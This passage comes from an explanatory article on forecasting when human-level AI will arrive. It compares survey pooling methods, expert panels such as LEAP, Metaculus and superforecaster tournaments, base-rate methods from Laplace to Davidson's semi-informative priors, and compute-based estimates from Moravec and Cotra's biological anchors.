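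His 50% date for FAOL under the original method is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

The flexible curves had almost no effect, so the differences come from merging the questions and from using the median. Comparing the median curve with the mean of the merged answers roughly separates these two effects. In 2110 the original curves give 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so the merged mean would be 65%, whereas the median curve has already reached 80% by 2103. Around 2048 the merged mean would be roughly 35%, while the median curve is only at 20%. Using the median therefore makes both early and very late arrival look less likely.

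It matters much less in the middle of the curve. Interpolating between the points in the table puts the 50% date for the merged mean in the 2070s as well, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers rather than from the new statistics.

The merged curve also takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the original HLMI curve. It looks more certain even though it combines two sets of answers that disagree by decades. That is a reason to be cautious about the narrower range. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", compared with "moderate" for merging the questions and "high" for the flexible curves, and he considers the mean a reasonable option too.

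Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether an analyst pools the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability. He suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. Hora and colleagues had shown in 2013 that it holds under certain conditions. With the mean, the two methods give very different curves, and averaging the years is useless here because a few people entered enormous numbers.

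### Disagreement and doubt look the same

A wide pooled curve can mean that each expert is unsure, or that the experts are sure of different things. For the mean of probabilities, Howerton and colleagues give a formula that separates the two:

*pooled variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means*.

If two experts give bell-shaped distributions centred on 2035 and 2075, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the average individual variance is 25 and the variance between their central dates is 400. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 425, or about 21 years, and disagreement between the experts accounts for 94% of the pooled variance. The pooled distribution has two peaks, with very little probability around 2055. Averaging the experts' years instead would give a single narrow peak at 2055, which both experts consider almost impossible.

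The 95% confidence band in the published survey graphs shows how precisely the survey estimates the average curve, not how much individual answers vary, so it shrinks as more people reply. A band covering 95% of individual curves would fill almost the whole graph, according to Adamczewski, who draws the middle half instead. On his merged data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation at 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than settled disagreement between people.

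A pooled curve may not match any single respondent's beliefs. This is true even of the median curve, because the respondent who gives the median probability for 2048 may not give the median probability for 2103.

The FAOL answers show the clearest split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near 0 and another with probabilities near 1. The HLMI answers varied widely but never split so sharply. A mean of about 50% in 2110 could easily be mistaken for widespread uncertainty, when many respondents were nearly certain in opposite directions. The median also hides such a split, and it can be unstable. If 51 of 100 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%, but it jumps to 98% if two people switch from 2% to 98%. The mean only moves from about 49% to 51%, but nobody gave an answer close to it.

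## What dates do forecasting panels and prediction platforms give?

The AI Impacts surveys collect quick answers from people chosen because they publish papers, and nobody rewards respondents for being right. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms instead ask repeatedly, so they can see when people change their minds. They also mix distant questions with ones that resolve within months, so they can find out who forecasts well. Many ask for written reasons, and some recruit superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts on world events.

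That has not produced agreement. The median dates these groups gave in 2026 for human-level or superhuman AI ran from about 2028 to 2050.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028, with new questions each month. The panel started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts came from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute started the project because there had been little systematic work on the full range of views among experts and the public.

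The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by that year overall. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

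Strictly, the panellists were forecasting when the panel would vote that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The other 20% also includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel never agrees that it does. The panel could be fooled into agreeing too early, but delay seems more likely, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and nobody will have tested them all. The panellists therefore probably expect AGI itself somewhat earlier than the published dates.

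The institute also describes the milestone in two ways. A footnote to its report requires AI to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and does not mention cost. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile in the main definition, so a reader who relied on the footnote would misunderstand the 2050 date.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Both groups therefore expect about two decades between AI that can usually do a day's programming and general agreement that AGI exists.

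LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can also show whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts changed little over those nine months, despite rapid progress in AI.

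### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of the panel.

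Critics found two mistakes. One was omitting the phrase "best match". Even the slow scenario included AI that could handle about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and household robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose, so choosing "slow" did not mean they expected everything in it.

The more serious mistake was to treat a share of votes as a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could have far more than a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%, but sees no chance that at least half will choose it. Another panellist who sees a 46% chance that exactly half the panel will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will also has an expected share of 23%. If the answers are expected shares, 23% fits any probability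 from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid".

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but agreed to restore the "best match" wording. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of *panellists* will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question does not have this problem, because the institute asked directly for the probability that more than half the panel would agree.

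The institute has since asked for forecasts conditional on the scenarios. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, the median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The next report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers a wave that closed on 7 July 2026. Neither report gives a new AGI date.

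### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone forecast. For a question about a date, each user spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site averages users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. It scores users once the question resolves. Barnett (2020) set the site's main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which stays open until December 2199, so users may wait a long time to be scored on it.

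To count, a single system has to pass four tests. One is a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The Longterm Wiki lists the others as robotics, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). The robotics test requires the kind of skill needed to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

In 2020 the median date was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By the end of October 2022 it was 2040, as Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, records. Since then it has moved in both directions:

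| Date of forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | not reported |
| Late July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The February 2026 figures come from 80,000 Hours and the others from Metaculus itself.

The passing of time can explain much of why the median forecast moved later during 2025. In early 2025, Metaculus users put 25% of their probability on roughly the next 20 months. About 15% of their total probability would have been on dates before February 2026. Removing those dates and rescaling the rest moves the median from 2030 to about 2032, even if nobody changes their mind. The remaining year or so of delay must have come from users changing their minds or new users joining.

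The fall from 2033 to November 2030 is more informative, because the passing of time pushes the median later. The range between the 25% and 75% dates also shrank from almost 17 years to less than nine between October 2025 and July 2026. But the site gives recent forecasts more weight, so a burst of activity by people who expect AGI soon could have produced some of this change even if nobody changed their mind.

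An easier question, from the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), is about a "weakly general" system, which must, for instance, solve school-level maths problems from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and in 2023 reached January 2026. By late July 2026 the median was September 2027.

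AI can now do mathematics far beyond school level, so that part of the test probably adds little to the wait. A single system has to pass every part, including the video game, and someone has to demonstrate that it can, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have also bet on the harder question. The market *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives an expected date of about 2036. This is a mean, which very late dates pull later, so it does not show that Manifold's traders are more sceptical than Metaculus users.

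### Superforecasters in 2022, and Sentinel

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Because the organisers could not wait decades to score the long-range answers, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This gives forecasters a reason to take care but may also encourage them to conform. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%, though only nine specialists answered.

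Hadshar gives these medians, the last from a follow-up survey that participants took over the next few months:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance by 2050 that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance by 2100 that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists | 74.8% | 85% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070, follow-up survey | 13% | 25% |

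"Advanced AI" meant a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Bostrom question depended on the judgement of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligent machines. In the follow-up survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that had changed the world about as much as such a replacement would.

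The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. A straight line between their two Bostrom figures gives about a 42% chance by 2070, three times the chance they gave AGI by that year in the follow-up. The follow-up's stricter definition and larger number of respondents may explain part of the difference, but neither can explain the answers about economic growth. In the follow-up, their median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. Any such year before 2070 would also count towards the 2100 forecast, so some of them must have contradicted themselves.

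In November 2026, Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The new date is almost two decades before the one LEAP's superforecasters gave for AGI in spring 2026, even though superhuman AI would normally be a harder milestone than AGI.

### Why the dates are decades apart

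Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from their definitions. A person could expect a machine to pass Metaculus's four tests in 2030 and still doubt that it would outperform strong professionals in every office job before 2050. Many of the occupations in LEAP's definition require carrying out long projects, which Metaculus's tests do not.

Different definitions don't fully explain why the tournament's superforecasters gave a later date than Metaculus users. 80,000 Hours lists the tournament's advanced AI question under the same definition as Metaculus's main one, but the tournament's version had no robotics test. Hadshar places the tournament's question between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. In October 2022, Metaculus users gave 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. The superforecasters gave 2060, but their date would have fallen between 2028 and 2040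 if definitions were the only difference.

Who chooses to take part probably matters more here. Metaculus users pick their own questions, and people who find AI exciting or alarming are more likely to pick questions about AI. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, which implies a median in the early 2040s. Its members had forecasting records at least as good as those of the tournament's superforecasters, so a lack of general forecasting skill is unlikely to explain their earlier date. The release of ChatGPT between the two sets of forecasts may explain some of the difference.

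Profession seems to matter less than interest in AI. Over LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust recent trends. In the tournament, those who expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more computing power and data. Others replied that this put too much weight on a few years of rapid progress, and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. Caution about recent trends has lately made AI forecasts less accurate, though it often helps in forecasting politics. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Lifland and colleagues, who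 now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, do more than extend past trends, because they think AI is already speeding up its own development.

LEAP may eventually provide better evidence about which forecasters to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it wants to find the panellists who were most accurate on near-term questions and see what they believe about other topics. If the most accurate panellists expect AGI much earlier than the rest of the panel, the 2050 median will be harder to defend.

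## What can be said from base rates alone?

Survey respondents, panellists and traders draw on what they know about AI. A forecaster can instead ignore nearly all of that and consider only how long people have pursued a goal without reaching it. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had gone 70 years without building AGI.

### From a run of failures to a probability

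The oldest rule for forecasting from base rates alone comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* recounts that he put the odds at about 1,826,251 to 1, based on 5,000 years of sunrises.

We can apply the rule to AGI by treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Laplace expressed ignorance about *p* by making every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that next year fails after *n* failures, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that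 it succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After 70 failures, that is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), so for the ten years to 2036 it is 10/81, or about 12%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same number without mentioning trials. If you come across something at no special moment in its life, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. It will last at least another *Y* times its present age only if you have arrived in the first 1/(1 + *Y*) of its life, so the chance of that is 1/(1 + *Y*). Ten more years is one seventh of the present age of the search for AGI, so the chance that the search lasts at least that much longer is 87.5%. That leaves a 12.5% chance of success by 2036.

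The two answers nearly match because Laplace's rule turns into Gott's as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 48%, and as the trials get shorter still, it approaches 50%. They recommend this limit, in which the chance of success in the next *t* years, after *T* years without success, is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

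Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's argument does not really produce a forecast. Among things observed at random moments, half are in the first half of their lives, but that holds before anyone has looked at their ages. Someone who already knows that the age is 70 years also needs a view about how long such things tend to last. In an earlier paper, also titled *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves points out that Gott had endorsed a version with such a view built in. That version spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so a total duration of one to ten days starts out as likely as one of ten to a hundred years, which is an unreasonable assumption for a major research project.

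### Lowering the opening odds

Laplace's rule has the same fault. With yearly trials, it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but replaces these starting odds. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

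Let the chance of success in the first year be 1/*F*. It is as if the forecaster had already seen *F* imaginary trials, one of them a success. (Laplace's rule is the case *F* = 2.) After *n* real failures there is one success in *F* + *n* trials, so the chance for next year is 1/(*F* + *n*). The chance that the next *m* years all fail is

*(F + n − 1)/(F + n) × (F + n)/(F + n + 1) × … × (F + n + m − 2)/(F + n + m − 1)*.

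Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of at least one success is

*m/(F + n + m − 1)*.

With *n* = 70, this gives:

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 3095 |

The median is *F* + *n* − 1 years away, so each further year of failure moves the median date two years later.

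Davidson preferred first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, and his central choice was 1/300. Starting from 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the chance for a ten-year period only from 3.2% to 2.6%, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 91% to 12%. On this model, the failures are a good reason to drop very optimistic views, but they don't show that AGI must be far off, as people often argue. Someone who puts the ten-year chance at 1% must have thought the problem extremely hard to begin with.

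Davidson also let the forecaster choose how strongly each failure lowers the estimate. The formula above assumes one imaginary success. Assuming half a success instead makes each real failure count double. With a first-year chance of 1/100, this would have cut his 2021 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimated the first-year chance from four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he lowered the probability they implied. A 25% chance of success within 100 years corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1/300, and a 50% chance within 50 years to about 1/50.

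Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer. He assumed there had been two in history, allowed for faster progress in modern times, and got a ceiling of 1/130. He got another ceiling, of 1/100, from the other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020, since giving all of them higher odds would mean expecting an implausible number of breakthroughs. The best data came from well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he thought these were the least like AGI.

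Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is his probability of AGI by 2036 when each trial is one year.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining each trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. A percentage suits someone who does not know even roughly how much work AGI needs, because going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

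He set the odds so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, so trials in AI were happening more than twice as fast. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. The chance rose proportionally less than the number of trials because faster growth also means more failed trials in the past.

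He also tried making each trial a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, which had been growing faster still. These were his results for AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

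Part of the increase in the last row comes from the starting date. For computation, Davidson put half his weight on a late start, on the theory that nobody had a real chance of building AGI until computers could roughly match a brain. A late start excludes most of the past failures.

Davidson's overall forecast gave the three ways of counting equal weight and put 10% on AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%). Even the top of the range for 2100 is below the roughly 40% by 2050 that LEAP's experts implied in spring 2026. Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and to about 4% if it had not arrived by the end of 2028.

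Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible can make someone who was less hopeful in 1956 more hopeful now. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. That rule made 70 years of failure very unlikely, so by 2026 this person should put the chance that AGI is impossible at 95% and the chance that it arrives within ten years at only 0.7%. Someone who started with the same 20% but a first-year chance of 1/100 would now put those chances at 30% and 3.9%. Davidson used a similar example in the online discussion of his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* to defend dropping Laplace's rule.

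### The choice of comparison

AGI belongs to many reference classes, and the method gives no way to choose among them, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Davidson's reviewers suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give far lower odds than his list of successful technologies. The class he considered most relevant allowed first-year chances from 1/3000 to 1/50, which in 2021 gave 0.5% and 12% for AGI by 2036. He called all his arguments for particular values "fairly weak", and he accepted in the online discussion that knowing about the failures so far may have lowered his range, which would mean he counted them twice.

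The starting date affects some forecasts a lot and others hardly at all. Under Laplace's rule, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raised the 2021 forecast from 20% to 43%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the same move raised it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start at about 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, which would cut the forecast to 0.2% if every year counted equally. Davidson instead weighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, because less progress towards AI was likely in those years than in a year of modern research. This reduced the seven millennia to between 139 and 220 trials and gave a forecast of about 3%.

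A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. That is too harsh, since a forecaster can derive one from a more natural judgement, such as the chance of success within a century. A better objection, raised in the discussion of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that technology improves, so later years should have a higher chance of success than earlier ones.

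Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI needs several independent achievements. The chance of finishing them all is tiny at first and climbs for some decades. When he held the chance of success within 100 years fixed, needing two achievements instead of one raised his estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and needing 100 raised it to 6.9%, so the unrealistic trials did not matter much. But that result depends on assuming that nobody knows how many achievements remain. If three are known to remain, and each follows Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%.

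The main weakness of this method is that it counts only complete success, so the formula gives the same result for 2026 whether the best AI system plays draughts or does research mathematics.

### How much evidence it takes to move the forecast

Davidson knew this and left the achievements out on purpose. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived, and he asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive. The answer is a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts using all the other evidence.

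Bayes' rule updates a starting probability on new evidence by converting it to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it won't. For example, if systems like today's would have a 50% chance of existing when AGI is less than ten years away, but only a 5% chance otherwise, the ratio is 10. A starting probability of 2.6% is odds of about 0.027. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%.

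| Starting chance within ten years | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (first-year chance 1/1000) | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| 2.6% (1/300) | 21% | 73% | 96% |
| 12% (Laplace) | 58% | 93% | 99% |

The choice of reference class hardly matters if the ratio is 1,000, but it matters a great deal if the ratio is 10. In that case, two people who agree completely about today's AI could reasonably give estimates of 9% and 58% because they chose different reference classes.

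Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio, and it is easy to exaggerate. Test scores, company revenue and researchers' opinions all reflect the same progress, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would count that progress several times. Still, a ratio of 10 does not seem high given what AI systems can now do, and it is enough for the evidence to outweigh the 70 years of failure. For AI, the base rate is now mostly useful for asking people who are nearly certain, in either direction, what evidence supports their confidence.

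### A starting point for whole brain emulation

Davidson recommends this method for research goals that have no close precedent and whose difficulty is deeply uncertain, and says it is no longer useful once people can measure how far along they are. Nobody has a good measure of progress toward human WBE as a whole, although there are trends for some of its parts.

If we assume, for illustration, that serious work on WBE began in 2006 and use Davidson's first-year chance of 1/300, then *n* = 20 and the chance of success is 24/343, or 7%, by 2050 and 19% by 2100. First-year chances of 1/1000 and 1/100 give 2% and 17% by 2050. Moving the start back to 1986 lowers the 2050 chance under the 1/300 assumption only from 7.0% to 6.6%.

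These figures are probably too high for a world without advanced AI. Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained effort by a serious field, but few neuroscientists are trying to emulate a human brain. If a calendar year counts as half a trial, the chance by 2050 falls to about 4%. But AI that could do most of the neuroscience would do many trials' worth of work in a year, and the formula does not account for that.

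Even so, a rough starting point helps in judging more detailed forecasts. If someone extends the trends in brain scanning and gets a 60% chance of human WBE by 2050, the odds rise from 0.075 to 1.5. To justify that increase, the scanning evidence would have to be 20 times more likely in a world where WBE arrives by 2050 than in one where it doesn't.

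## Can computing power be used to predict the date of human-level AI?

Forecasters can use computing power to try to measure how far AI researchers still are from human-level AI, which the base-rate formula does not take into account. They estimate how much computation human-level AI requires and how fast the amount developers can afford is growing, then calculate the year in which developers will be able to afford enough.

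Decades of records show how fast computers have improved. The computing power needed for human-level AI is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built such a system yet. Most forecasters have therefore based their estimates on the human brain.

### Computers as fast as a brain

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He calculated that a retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second.

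The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted from past trends that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. This was about right. By 2020 a chip costing roughly $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted.

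According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec used computing power to predict in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s.

Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he originally estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations a second. He later raised that estimate a hundredfold, but he had also found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the correction delays the forecast by only ten years. When computing power grows exponentially, even a very large error in the estimated requirement may change the predicted date only modestly.

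For a more careful estimate, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- count the operations needed to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- scale up from a part that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did
- use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
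- look at how much information its parts exchange

Carlsmith relied mostly on the first method, which gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures are for matching what a brain can do, which may take much less computation than simulating its cells. They apply only if someone has written the right software and the computer has enough memory.

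Developers create modern AI software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith describes an image-recognition program that used about 10¹⁹ operations for training and about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computation it would take to *train* a sufficiently capable system. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated the year in which a single project could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

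Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There is no single answer, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI gives these figures in a 2022 guide to the report:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
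| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

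The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

For the lifetime anchor, a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra used a much higher figure because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because developers had already trained systems with roughly 10²⁴ operations by 2020, none of which was transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm.

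The three neural network anchors depend on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might wait months. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes about a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

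The cumulative weight, starting from the smallest anchor, passes one half within the medium-horizon group, so the median requirement is around 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, more than eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer.

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years, up to a maximum of 1% of the largest country's economic output. She also assumed limits on how far prices could fall and algorithms could improve. Until those limits apply, the three trends combine to give about a 2.5-fold gain each year.

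The product of computation and algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. If *R* is the required amount and *C(t)* is the amount a project can afford in year *t*, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then is

*F(t) = P(R ≤ C(t))*.

This came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Changing the inputs within a range she considered defensible changed the probabilities greatly. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones.

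In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing her report, Cotra warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human experts by the end of that year, according to a forum summary of her article on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In the 2020 model, the probability for the whole decade was only 8%, though for a different milestone. In February, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on the same blog, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

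### A worked example

An invented example shows how the arithmetic turns computation into dates. Suppose a forecaster expresses the required effective compute as a power of ten and believes that the exponent follows a bell curve with mean 31 and standard deviation 3. Projects can afford 10²⁶ operations in 2026, and the exponent grows by *g* a year. If the requirement turns out to be 10ʳ, the date is

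*2026 + (r − 26)/g*.

With tenfold growth a year, *g* is 1. The median requirement is five orders of magnitude away, so the median date is 2031. The middle 68% of the curve covers exponents from 28 to 34, or dates from 2028 to 2034, so a millionfold range in the requirement becomes a six-year range in the date.

If the exponent grows by only 0.5 a year, the median moves to 2036 and the middle 68% runs from 2030 to 2042. The wait and the uncertainty both double, although the forecaster's beliefs about the requirement have not changed.

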